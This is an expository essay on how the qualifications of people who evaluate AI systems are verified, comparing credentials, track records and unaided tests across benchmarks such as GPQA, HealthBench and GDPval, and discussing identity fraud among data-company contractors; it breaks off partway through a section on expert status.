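# Verifying the qualifications of people who evaluate AI systems

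## Who evaluates AI systems, and what do they need to know?

People evaluate an AI system to find out what it can do and what could go wrong when it is used. Software does much of the routine work, such as putting thousands of questions to a language model and counting the right answers. But people wrote most of those questions and decided which answers count as right, and people read and judge any output that can't be scored by counting. An *evaluator*, here, is a person whose judgement is used to assess an AI system. Verifying an evaluator's qualifications means finding out whether that person knows enough about the subject for their judgement to be worth having.

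Verifying evaluators' qualifications was already difficult, and AI systems have made it harder. They now answer questions that only a few specialists can check, and an evaluator who cannot check an answer can ask another AI system for a judgment and submit it as their own.

### The kinds of evaluator

*Raters* read a model's answers and say which is better, or score each one. Developers train models on these judgments, so later models will do more of whatever raters reward.

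*Question writers* and *reviewers* make benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that laboratories use to compare their models. Their mistakes distort the score of every model tested. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used benchmark of 2,500 hard questions from many academic fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed these questions with subject experts, using AI systems as a cross-check. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143, and left 689 unresolved, tagging each of these with the specialist knowledge needed to settle it.

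A model's score can depend heavily on the reviewers, as the physics part of the same exam shows. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt and removed the faulty ones. The model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The rise came from removing questions, since the model averaged about 96 right answers on the original 202 and about 91 on the 116 that remained. The old score badly understated the model's ability if the physicists removed the right questions, but the new score overstates it if they removed sound ones. Because they reviewed only the model's failures, they also could not catch a faulty question on which the model happened to match a wrong answer.

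*Graders* mark answers against written criteria, and the result of any open-ended test is only as reliable as their marking. In *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026), two supervising pharmacists decided whether five chatbots had spotted 270 known problems in 100 prescriptions, including 94 errors of usage or dosage. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under it, developers would report who their graders were, how they found them, and whether the graders could tell a model's answers from a human's.

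*Baseline participants* take the same test as the model, so that readers can tell whether a score of 60% is poor or superhuman. Weak participants make a model look strong. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in experimental research, recruited 24 researchers with experience related to their tasks. It paid each of them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, used biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience as its human baseline. It checked their CVs and forbade AI assistance. It then looked at screenshots of their work and compared their submissions with AI-written answers, because a participant who uses AI no longer provides a human baseline.

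*Red-teamers* try to draw dangerous or forbidden behaviour out of a model. If they find none, a developer may count that as evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence if the red-teamers would not have recognised a workable recipe for a toxin. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) also objects that human red-teaming can rest on undocumented or arbitrary definitions of what is being tested, which nobody can verify afterwards.

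*Auditors* examine a developer's systems, tests and safety claims from outside, and regulators and the public rely on auditors to check what they cannot inspect themselves. McCaslin and colleagues propose that when a developer keeps hazardous details out of a public report, an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, should see the details and attest to them in the report.

### Four graders of drug doses

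Suppose a hospital wants to know how far it can trust a language model's answers about drug doses, and hires four people to mark the answers right or wrong. The first is a kidney specialist, a licensed physician who understands how the body absorbs and clears drugs. The second is a dermatologist, also licensed, who seldom prescribes the drugs in question. The third is a pharmacologist who has studied drug clearance for twenty years but has no licence to practise medicine. The fourth, whom we will call the copyist, also has no licence, and he pastes each answer into a second AI system and submits its verdict.

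One of the model's answers recommends the usual adult dose for a patient whose kidneys work at a quarter of the normal rate. In healthy people, the kidneys remove half of this drug and the liver removes the other half. The pharmacologist can calculate that the patient clears the drug at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 of the usual rate. Repeated usual doses would therefore build up to 1.6 times the intended concentration, so the daily dose should be reduced by more than a third. The kidney specialist recognises the problem from experience and could do the same calculation. The dermatologist recognises the figure as the standard adult dose and approves the answer, and the copyist approves it if the second AI system does.

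A *credential* is a statement by a third party about a person's training or standing, such as a degree, licence, certificate or post. The two physicians hold the licence and the pharmacologist does not. The third party matters because a person's own claim to expertise may carry no information. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared how well people and language models can tell whether "they" in a sentence is singular or plural. Crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English language scored 68.5%, and those who did not scored 69.0%. The most likely explanation given in the paper is that the recruitment site never made clear what expertise in "English language" meant.

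A *track record* is a person's measured past performance on tasks similar to the one at hand. The similarity matters because a dermatologist may have years of excellent results on rashes and none on kidneys.

*Independent understanding* is the ability to judge a matter from one's own grasp of the reasons, without taking the verdict from the system under evaluation or any other AI system. The pharmacologist's sum is an example, as is the work of the pharmacists in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), who revised medication questions and then picked the answer they believed correct, whether or not the model had picked it too. The copyist is an *AI-dependent evaluator*, someone whose verdicts follow an AI system's whether or not the system is right.

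Researchers tend to use the word "expert" for different kinds of qualification without distinguishing between them. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 machine-learning publications that refer to experts or non-experts, and found that 51 gave no explicit criterion for the label. Where Díaz and Smith could find or infer a criterion, it was mostly education, profession or time spent in a field. None of their categories corresponds to a measured score.

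To measure its graders' accuracy, the hospital needs an *answer key*, the set of answers it treats as correct. It can then mix *gold items*, tasks whose answers it already knows, into the graders' work and count how many each grader gets right. This count is only as reliable as the key. On CMT-Benchmark, an expert-written set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, the physicists working with Ansari and colleagues had to repair the problem or the reference solution in 29 cases. If the hospital's key contained the dermatologist's mistake, the pharmacologist's correct answer would be marked wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates wrong keys from two other defects, ambiguous questions and faulty grading, as when a grading program rejects "4.00" because the key has "4".

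A *rubric* is a written list of criteria that a grader uses to score an answer. One criterion in *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025) is how accurately a model flags dosing concerns for elderly patients or those with impaired kidneys, and the four graders disagreed on it. A stricter rubric leaves less to the grader's judgment. Huang and colleagues allowed a point only when a chatbot named a problem in the official key and gave a reason consistent with it. This made marking easier, but the main score did not account for any false problems that a chatbot raised, though the pharmacists noted them.

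*Inter-rater agreement* is how often evaluators give the same verdict, usually corrected for chance. For two graders the common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them gives each verdict. A kappa of zero means agreement no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement. The two pharmacists in the prescription study agreed on 262 of 270 items, or 97.04%. Their kappa of 0.938 implies that they would have agreed on about 52% by chance.

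Agreement figures depend heavily on the question. *Validation of an updated French national tool for reporting pharmacist interventions*, a pharmacy study that did not involve AI, gives a kappa of 0.783 for recognising doses that are too high and 0.448 for doses that are too low or too infrequent. In another pharmacy study, *Targeting antimicrobial restriction*, seven clinical pharmacists and physicians reached only "slight" agreement, the bottom band of the usual scale, on how much various interventions mattered clinically. So disagreement does not prove that a grader is unqualified. Two graders who copy their answers from the same AI system could also agree on every item, including the ones they both get wrong, so agreement does not prove that they are qualified.

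The hospital can check its graders by reading their CVs, looking up their scores on past grading, or giving them an *unaided test*, which they take under supervision without AI or other outside help.

| Grader | CV check for a medical licence | Score on past grading | Unaided test on doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney specialist | Pass | High | High |
| Dermatologist | Pass | High if past items were easy or about skin | Low |
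| Pharmacologist | Fail | High, if anyone has let him grade | High |
| Copyist | Fail, but only for want of a licence | About as high as the second AI system's | Low |

The CV check accepts the dermatologist and rejects the pharmacologist. It rejects the copyist only because he or she has no medical licence, so a copyist with one would pass. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that organisations relying on benchmarks to show regulatory compliance should disclose the credentials of the people who designed the hardest questions. This would be useful, but it would fill in only the first column of the table.

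Past scores work better for judging the pharmacologist and worst for judging the copyist, who could have the best record of the four. In *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025), pharmacists of three ranks answered single-choice questions on prescription review with accuracies of 0.833 to 0.902, while the model Grok-4 reached 0.941. Anyone relaying that model's answers would have beaten the average of the most senior rank. The copyist would do less well on open-ended review. The five chatbots in the study by Huang and colleagues caught between 45% and 79% of the usage and dosage errors, though these were public web versions from April 2026 and one was an old, small model.

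An evaluator who copies an AI's answers can be hard to tell from a doctor when the judgements are more subjective. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, AI raters and two doctors scored the disclaimers and referral advice in chatbot answers. The AI raters' average kappa with the doctors ranged from 0.33 to 0.71, while the doctors' kappa with each other ranged from 0.58 to 0.76. On one chatbot's answers, an AI rater agreed with the doctors slightly more than they agreed with each other.

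The unaided test identifies both the copyist and the dermatologist. But good prescribers look doses up, so a test that forbids reference books can also penalize a careful physician for not having memorized them.

### Which roles need expertise

Evaluators most need deep subject knowledge when no reliable answer key exists yet. This applies to people who write or review specialist questions, red-teamers in fields such as biology, and graders judging arguments that nobody has marked before. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics challenges, Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official solutions, so their physicists derived the answers themselves. They covered 56 of the 70 challenges because they lacked the people and expertise for the rest. Auditors need to understand testing and evidence, but they need scientific knowledge only for the parts of an audit that depend on it. Baseline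 participants need the level of knowledge implied by the comparison, so a claim that a model is "better than the average adult" requires a baseline of average adults.

Plenty of evaluation needs only careful reading. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 230 consumer questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen. Two annotators labelled every question using the printed drug facts and a shared guide, and agreed on 222 of them (κ = 0.945). One chatbot approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because the total stayed within 4,000 mg, overlooking the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose. A careful reader can catch that error without knowing pharmacology. The annotators labelled questions "ambiguous" if they called for clinical judgement or lacked necessary information, so a dermatologist should do as well as a pharmacologist on the rest.

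One review can involve both kinds of work. An automatic scorer on a physics benchmark gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18. Anyone who knows school algebra can see that these are equal, but it takes a physicist to notice that a problem lacks a boundary condition.

Some questions are about the evaluator's own preferences, and no degree makes her a better authority on which of two answers she likes. Problems arise when someone treats those preferences as judgments of accuracy. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, recruited 300 lay participants for experiments on medical answers, some by doctors and some by an early language model. Participants found the AI answers that physicians had labelled low in accuracy about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. Their ratings help show what patients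 will believe and follow, but they weren't qualified to grade the medical content. A single rubric may well include questions of both accuracy and preference. In *Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions*, two experts gave a chatbot's answer about adjusting a warfarin dose the same mark for accuracy but differed by a point on clarity and completeness.

Other roles require knowledge that no university certifies. The annotators who looked for cultural errors in *JuICE* (2026) were native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the relevant country. Díaz and Smith describe a study in which community members spotted gang-related details in Twitter posts that social work graduate students had missed.

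Evaluating a soft subject sometimes takes expertise too. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examined conversations in which experts had judged the reply to a person in distress as dismissive. In 48% of those conversations, at least one crowdworker judged the reply as validating or understanding. Experts never disagreed with one another in this way.

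## How are evaluators chosen today?

Nobody needs a licence to rate AI answers or write benchmark questions. Laws and professional bodies set some requirements for auditors, but otherwise each laboratory, university group or company decides whom to accept. Most check some mix of applicants' identity, credentials and experience, past performance, and knowledge, which they test with questions or a sample task before applicants start.

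### Choosing by academic record

LMR-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce code from published research on language models. The agent gets a paper and its code with one or more functions removed, and has to write the missing part. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LMR-BENCH*, recruited 30 specialists to check material for the benchmark, with three of them examining each paper independently. Every specialist had to meet at least two of these conditions:

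- a doctorate, or several peer-reviewed publications in a relevant discipline
- two or more first-author papers at leading conferences or journals in the past five years
- service as a reviewer for one of those venues, or comparable standing as a researcher

The rule is less strict than it looks because the same two papers can satisfy its first two conditions. Someone with two recent first-author papers already has more than one peer-reviewed publication.

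All three conditions concern the person's academic record, and Yan and colleagues don't describe testing the specialists. Publications are more direct evidence of ability than a degree, because other researchers have judged what the person produced. But they aren't a track record in this job. The specialists had to confirm the correctness of unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code gives the right output, and someone who writes good papers may not be good at that.

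Twelve researchers built the tasks, and they had to get each paper's official code running before they could write a task from it. This was a partial check on their qualifications, because people who did not understand the code would probably have got stuck. But the group dropped any code whose errors they could not resolve, so failing to get it running did not count against a researcher.

*M2-Verify* had looser requirements for its evaluators. It is a benchmark for checking whether a scientific figure and its caption support a claim, with claims from medicine and 16 other subject categories, including astrophysics, economics and quantum physics. Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 92 "verified domain experts" to check samples of the data through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. The team used the site's filters to select US residents with graduate degrees.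 Medical claims required a degree in medicine, nursing or health sciences. All other claims required only a graduate degree in any field of science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so a civil engineer could judge claims about general relativity.

The participants averaged about 2,524 approved submissions on Prolific. These approvals are evidence of past performance only in that earlier researchers accepted the work. They don't show that the work involved judging scientific claims, or that the participants judged any correctly.

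Pairs of these participants assessed 200 claims without seeing the official labels. They agreed on 79.6% of the general science claims and 65.4% of the medical ones. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but the figures seem to be raw percentages. If each participant had split their verdicts evenly between "supported" and "refuted", they would have agreed on half the claims by chance, and kappa would be about 0.59 for general science and 0.31 for medicine. These are rough estimates because participants could also answer that they were unable to verify a claim. The researchers attribute the low medical figure to the difficulty of medical images. Poor qualifications would also lower agreement, and without a knowledge test there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

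In a later phase, different participants saw each claim with its official label, and they endorsed 84.9% of the medical labels. The researchers say this is because checking a label takes less effort than producing one. But the result would look much the same if some participants had deferred to the label.

GPQA, an earlier benchmark, shows how much the field of a degree can matter. People with doctorates, or working towards them, wrote difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry (Rein et al., 2023). Other specialists in the same field as each question got 65% right. People with similar training in other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would have scored 25%. Question writers earned bonuses for questions that outsiders failed, so the gap is probably wider than it would be on ordinary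 material. Even so, a filter that accepts any science degree would admit the people who scored 34%.

GPQA's method also tests the questions and the specialists together. When a specialist's answer differs from the writer's, at least one of two qualified people has made a mistake, or the question is unclear. The specialists scored 74%, not counting the mistakes they later recognised as their own.

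For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, Arora and colleagues (2025) used a much larger panel made up entirely of physicians. The 262 physicians, who between them had practised in 60 countries and covered 26 specialties, wrote the criteria for scoring the answers. A panel of that size will include both the kidney specialist and the dermatologist from the hospital example, so it matters a good deal which physician receives which question.

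### Testing applicants before they start

*Xpertbench* (2026) used both credentials and two tests to select experts. ByteDance Seed, the Chinese technology company's AI research group, recruited more than 1,000 professionals to write tasks in finance, law, medicine and other fields. It found them through open registration, referrals and outside vendors, and all had at least three years of practical experience. Together they held 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences.

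Each recruit first took a proficiency exam in their field, then did a trial task under the same instructions as the real work. At least one senior annotator from the field reviewed the trial and could reject it or send it back for revision. The group excluded people whose work was weak or inconsistent.

The two tests detect different weaknesses. A dermatologist who applied to write kidney questions might fail the examination, while a knowledgeable chemist who wrote vague questions would pass it and fail the trial. The benchmark's description of recruitment omits details that affect how much either test proves, such as what questions were on the examination, how many people failed, and whether anyone supervised it. If applicants took it at home with an AI system open, someone who copied the system's answers could have passed. For the trial, somebody must also first establish that the senior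 annotators are competent.

Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro then drafted the scoring criteria for each task, an expert refined them, and at least one more expert in the same field reviewed the result. Senior experts spot-checked about 30% of the tasks. Editing a draft can require as much knowledge as writing one, if the editor checks every line. But when the draft is sound, nobody can tell from the finished criteria whether the editor checked it or approved it without reading it.

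OpenAI used a longer sequence of checks for GDPval, which tests models on realistic work from 44 occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) required at least four years of professional experience, and the experts they chose had 14 on average. Applicants had to submit a CV, pass a video interview and a background check, complete training and pass a quiz. The background check mainly protects against false identities and invented careers. A quiz that follows training may measure little more than whether applicants understood the instructions, so it doesn't test their skill in a profession such as nursing or accountancy.

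Forum AI, a company that builds automated graders from expert judgement, claims to examine how candidates for its panels reason. According to the company's own account of its method, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), every candidate works through some cases that already have scores and others that are ambiguous. The aim is to see whether the candidate reasons thoroughly and with discipline, not whether the answers match the company's.

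In principle this is a better test than counting right answers. The pharmacologist could explain why a patient with weak kidneys needs a lower dose, while the dermatologist could not justify approving the usual one. But whoever assesses the reasoning has to understand the subject too, or a fluent wrong argument will pass. The company's description of the exercises gives no pass mark or failure rate. The panel members help define a good answer, and a largely separate pool of raters applies those standards to a sample of model answers. Goldfarb and colleagues list credentials for the raters, such as tenure in a relevant field or decades of reporting on a subject.

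### Hiring through data companies

AI laboratories also buy expert judgement from data companies, which recruit specialists and pay them to write and grade material. Mercor, one of these companies, has an AI system interview applicants by video. Because these interviews cost little, a company can offer them to everyone instead of only those with the most impressive CVs. That could help the pharmacologist, whom a filter for medical licences would reject. The video also records each applicant's face and voice, which gives some protection against people who apply under stolen identities.

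The AI interview has two weaknesses as a test of knowledge. Applicants can read answers from a second screen, and the AI interviewer may make the same errors that the company is hiring people to catch. For example, an AI system that wrongly classifies the usual dose of a drug as safe for a patient with weak kidneys may mark down an applicant who says otherwise.

Data companies also run background checks and use software to monitor contractors while they work. Monitoring can expose contractors who paste tasks into a chatbot, and companies have dismissed people for using AI. It reveals less about contractors who type their own answers, because the software records what they do but not whether they understand it.

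Mercor claims to accept 1 to 2 percent of applicants. Even if that is accurate, it is little evidence of the quality of the people accepted, because a company with 10,000 applicants for 150 places will accept 1.5 percent of them even if it chooses at random. Some applicants complain that selection seems arbitrary. They may be right, although a rejected specialist usually can't tell whether the cause was a bad interview or a lack of projects in their field. A company could test how consistent its selection is by interviewing a sample of applicants twice and publishing how often the decision changed. It could also compare interview scores with people's later accuracy on gold items.

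### Twelve workers out of two hundred

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues (2022) tried to find good evaluators of computer-written document summaries without asking about degrees. They recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and limited participation to workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

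Two hundred people entered. They studied definitions and worked examples, then judged three summaries on six yes-or-no points, such as whether everything in the summary also appeared in the document. The researchers compared these judgements with their own. Sixty-two people failed an attention check, which told them to ignore the task and select particular answers. Another 112 made more than one mistake. That left 26 people, 8 with no mistakes and 18 with one.

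The next stage asked workers to score 40 summaries. It had no pass mark, so everyone who finished qualified. Of the 26 people left after the knowledge test (13% of entrants), 19 began this stage and 12 finished. The drop from 26 to 12 therefore reflected stamina and willingness. The whole process cost $514, or about $43 per qualified worker. The first stage paid only $2.80 an hour, which may help explain why so many people were not paying attention.

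A test this short will also turn away capable people. If all 18 judgements counted, the chance that a worker who is right 90% of the time makes no more than one mistake would be

0.9¹⁸ + 18 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.45

More than half of such workers would fail. A longer test would lose fewer of them, but it would cost more to run.

The 12 who remained agreed with one another more than the researchers' own colleagues did. Kappa reached 0.55 for the best-matched pair of workers, against 0.27 among three members of the researchers' laboratories who did the same task. These figures measure agreement within each group, not whether the workers agreed with the experts. Zhang and colleagues warn that annotators who share a bias can agree on wrong answers. Their method could encourage this, since everyone who passed the first stage had matched the same researchers' judgements. Both groups rated the 40 summaries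 only on how well each captured the most important information, which was the most subjective of the six points, so there was no independent answer to show which group judged better.

One of the 12 workers had probably stopped trying, since they submitted most tasks in less time than a person would normally need to read the article. This worker had passed the test, the attention check and the filter for a 99% approval rate. Removing their scores raised agreement among the qualified workers from 0.396 to 0.454 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters.

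### Choosing people for a human baseline

The 24 researchers in *TasteVal* had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task, and the benchmark used only the best attempt as its expert baseline, so an expert who had strong credentials but did poorly had no effect on the result. This kind of selection requires an objective way to score the work, which *TasteVal* had. It also means that the benchmark compares models with the best of a few experts on each task, whose score may partly reflect luck, rather than with a typical expert.

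The ban on AI help did not cover programming, because the same AI coding agent ran every experiment for both humans and models. Participants could also break such a ban, so someone has to check whether they follow it, as ABC-Bench did.

Recruiting people at this level is expensive. The average human attempt in *TasteVal* cost $9,123, with the researchers' time counted at $119 an hour. By comparison, the participants who checked M2-Verify earned $14 an hour on average.

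### What reports should disclose

Readers can judge a selection procedure only if the report describes it. The STREAM standard, proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, specifies the minimum that a report should disclose about the people involved in a test and what it needs to disclose for full credit.

| People | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Writers of the answer key or rubric | Qualifications and affiliation, or for an unmodified public benchmark its name and the designers' affiliation | Any checks on the key or rubric, and the treatment of ambiguous questions |
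| Graders | Specific qualifications, affiliation, instructions, whether grading was blind, whether agreement was high | Number of graders, recruitment, graders per answer, how they settled disagreements, an agreement statistic |
| Baseline participants | Number, field, education or experience, time allowed, resources available | Recruitment, incentives, time actually spent |

These criteria would expose some weak procedures. A report on M2-Verify that gave the "specific domain" of each expert would show which kinds of scientist had judged the physics claims. But none of the criteria in the table covers how anyone confirmed the qualifications. A developer could write "five graders with doctorates in microbiology" and meet the minimum on qualifications whether it had tested them, seen their certificates or taken their word for it. McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard concerns the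 quality of reporting, not of the evaluation itself. Readers would learn much more from one extra line stating which checks each group had to pass and how many people failed.

### Common and rare checks

Credentials or professional experience are by far the most common requirement. Tests before the work begins are less common, and of the projects in the table below, only the Mechanical Turk study reports how many people failed. Projects that consider past performance usually look at publications or approved tasks, and none chose people by their measured accuracy on similar work. Their descriptions of recruitment also don't mention a supervised test without AI help, which was the only check that caught both the dermatologist and the copyist in the hospital example. A dash in the table means the description mentions no check of that kind.

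| Case | Identity | Credential or experience | Past performance | Knowledge or sample task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMR-Bench, Yan and colleagues | – | Two of three academic conditions | Publications and reviewing, with no measure of accuracy | – |
| M2-Verify, Ansari and colleagues | – | Graduate degree, through the website's filter | Approved submissions of any kind | – |
| *Xpertbench* | – | Three years' experience | – | Examination and reviewed trial task |
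| *TasteVal* | – | Directly related research experience | Best attempt kept, after recruitment | – |
| GDPval | Background check | CV and four years' experience | – | Interview, and quiz after training |
| Forum AI, Goldfarb and colleagues (company's account) | – | Professional record | – | Practice cases, assessed for reasoning |
| Mechanical Turk, Zhang and colleagues | – | – | Over 1,000 approved tasks and 99% approval | Three test summaries and an attention check |

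## What does a credential show?

A hospital that hires a licensed physician to mark answers about drug doses relies on five claims:

- the credential is real
- it belongs to the person doing the work
- it covers the subject of the answers
- it is still current
- people who hold it usually judge such answers well

If any of these five claims is false, the credential gives no reason to trust the marking. As an invented example, suppose each of the first four is true 99% of the time, and 70% of people with a genuine, current credential in the right subject judge well. The probability that all five are true is then 0.99⁴ × 0.70, or about 67%. Perfect checks on the first four would raise it only to 70%, while using a credential for which 90% of holders judge well would raise it to 86%. An employer who only inspects documents can do nothing about the fifth claim, that the holder judges well.

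A false claim doesn't prove that someone judges badly, either. The pharmacologist in the hospital example has no licence at all.

### Whose credential is it?

A university or licensing body can usually confirm that it gave a qualification to someone with a particular name. Asking the issuer is safer than trusting a copy from the applicant. But the issuer's confirmation doesn't show that the applicant is the person named, so someone who uses a real physician's name will pass a licence check.

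In April 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts sentenced a New Jersey man to nine years in prison for leading a fraud that, according to prosecutors, placed North Korean IT workers at more than 100 American companies. Gerut (2026) reports that his network stole the identities of more than 80 Americans.

Identity checks stop only some fake identities. Biometric Update's *Github reveals how North Korean hackers create synthetic identities to infiltrate businesses* describes a team that invented at least 135 people and passed just over 40% of the identity checks it attempted. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, a team that tried three times would pass at least once 78% of the time. The team was opening accounts on email and professional networking sites, so its success rate might be very different at a company that interviews applicants by video.

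Former staff of Mercor, a data company that interviews applicants with an AI system, suspected that something similar had happened there. They told Forbes that North Korean operatives seemed to have used stolen credentials to get past the company's identity checks (*Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration*, 2026). *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi*, in Forbes' Croatian edition, adds that staff considered these contractors among the best at programming tasks, and that one source said they worked up to 80 hours a week and delivered exceptionally good code. Mercor later tested several identity-checking systems and set up an anti-fraud team. The Mercor story rests mainly on what former staff told a magazine, unlike the Massachusetts case, which ended in a prison sentence.

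If those staff were right, the contractors had false credentials but did excellent work, so they would have passed a coding test and failed an identity check. The dermatologist is the opposite case, since all his documents are genuine but he approves a dangerous dose. An employer therefore has to check identity and ability separately.

An evaluator's identity matters even when their work is good. Evaluators may see confidential material, and some at Mercor worried that the contractors could learn which kinds of data AI companies value most. New employees can have wide access too. *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data* (Zorz, 2026) reports that some suspected impostors got as far as onboarding at firms where any new account could open sensitive files.

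False identities can also defeat the practice of asking several people for a verdict. GitHub found one operator who controlled at least 21 personas. Three independent graders who are each right 80% of the time will reach a correct majority verdict about 90% of the time:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If one person runs all three accounts, the majority is right only 80% of the time. The accounts would also agree on every item, which would make this panel look better than an honest one.

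The people who choose evaluators can also abuse the process. Several former employees told Forbes that a manager at Mercor signed up two close relatives as "experts" and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. The company recovered the money. Checking the relatives' passports would not have exposed this, because they were presumably who they claimed to be.

### Does it cover the subject?

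The word "expert" often leaves unclear how relevant a person's training is to the task. Díaz and Smith found one publication whose "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Even a biology professor may know little about the part of biology a question covers.

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (*Epistemic Trespassing*, 2019) says that people trespass when they are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. They may lack the other field's evidence, its skills or both. Many questions draw on several fields, so a specialist can trespass while answering the question they were hired to answer. Suppose a model recommends an antibiotic for a skin infection in a patient with weak kidneys. A dermatologist can judge whether the drug suits the infection, but may lack the expertise to judge whether the dose is right for someone with weak kidneys.

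It is hard for experts to notice when they are judging a question outside their field. A dermatologist checking an AI system's answer about a drug dose would have to know something about drug clearance to realise that the question depended on it. He does know that the figure is the standard adult dose, and this makes him more confident in the wrong verdict.

Research funding provides some evidence that closeness to the subject matters. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) compared evaluators' assessments of research proposals with the funded projects' later publications, citations and online attention. Evaluators' ability to predict these outcomes depended on their expertise, and assessments by people with specific knowledge of the proposal's domain had predictive value. However, citations are an imperfect measure of good research,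 and specialists may partly be predicting what their own colleagues will cite. The GPQA results avoid that problem and support the same conclusion, since specialists did far better on questions from their own field than on those from other sciences.

Some skills carry over from one field to another. A statistician can spot an unfair comparison in a paper on viruses, and a physicist can check the algebra in an economics answer. A specialist asked to grade a neighbouring subject could therefore mark which parts of each answer they feel able to judge and pass the rest to someone else. This works only if graders lose nothing by declining, because a grader who is paid per verdict has a reason to guess.

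Even a close match between specialist and subject may not be enough. The *Virology Capabilities Test*, by Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialties. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8%.

The human score is low partly because the test's writers wanted difficult questions and gave credit for an answer only if it included every correct statement and no wrong ones. The result still means that a doctorate in virology, even in the right branch, is weak evidence that someone can grade answers at this level, though it doesn't show that virologists misunderstand four fifths of their specialty. A virologist who copied o3's answers would have scored roughly twice the human average.

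### Is it current?

A paper certificate doesn't change when the issuer withdraws the qualification it records. In Britain, anyone can check a doctor's standing on the General Medical Council's (GMC) medical register. Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues (2018) followed the register from September 2008 to January 2017 in *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*. Of 380,583 doctors, 6,158 received some sanction in that time, and the register records 680 removals and 2,250 suspensions, none of which an employer would have found by looking only at old certificates.

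Knowledge can also go out of date while the licence remains valid. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected studies published between 1966 and June 2004 that related doctors' knowledge and quality of care to their age or years in practice. Just over three quarters of the studies (45) found that performance declined with time, 32 of them on every outcome measured and 13 on only some.

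Comparing older doctors with younger ones can't show whether the older doctors got worse or had learned a different kind of medicine. Medicine changed a great deal over those decades, as hospitals adopted evidence-based guidelines and began to measure doctors' performance. A doctor who trained earlier could do badly on measures built around the new guidelines without having forgotten anything. Either explanation, though, is a reason for someone hiring a grader to ask when the grader last studied the subject.

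These studies compared qualified doctors with one another, so they are not evidence against requiring some experience, and GDPval's four-year minimum may well be sensible. The studies are evidence against assuming that a grader with thirty years' experience is better than one with ten. In a fast-moving subject such as machine learning, recent work may be more informative than a long career. LMR-Bench, for example, counts leading first-author papers only from the past five years.

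Repeated testing is another way to check that knowledge is current. The American Board of Internal Medicine, which certifies specialists in the United States, publicised a study of more than 4,000 hospital doctors who took part in its continuing knowledge assessment in 2022 and 2023. Patients of the doctors in the top quarter had a seven-day death rate 8% lower than patients of those in the bottom quarter. The hospital stays came from the two years before the doctors joined the assessment, so the study shows that higher scores were associated with better outcomes, but not that they predicted later outcomes. The board also has an interest in the result because it runs the assessment.

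### Do respected experts judge better?

If credentials and long experience make people better judges, the experts whom colleagues respect most should also be the most accurate. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested this in six workshops with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. Participants ranged from relative novices to people with 50 years' experience. They described their training and careers to one another, then privately scored themselves and everyone else from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to do. The researchers measured each person's status by the average score their colleagues gave them.

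Participants then estimated the answers to between five and ten factual questions about their subject. The answers came in different units, so the researchers rescaled each question to make the lowest value 0 and the highest 1, counting the true value among them. If r is an expert's rescaled answer, x the rescaled truth and N the number of questions, the expert's error is

error = (1/N) × Σ |log₁₀((r + 1) / (x + 1))|

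If the answers to a question range from 100 to 900 and the truth is 300, an expert might answer 500. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the expert's answer is r = 0.5 and the truth is x = 0.25, so the error is log₁₀(1.5/1.25), or about 0.08. A perfect answer has an error of 0, and the worst possible answer has an error of about 0.30.

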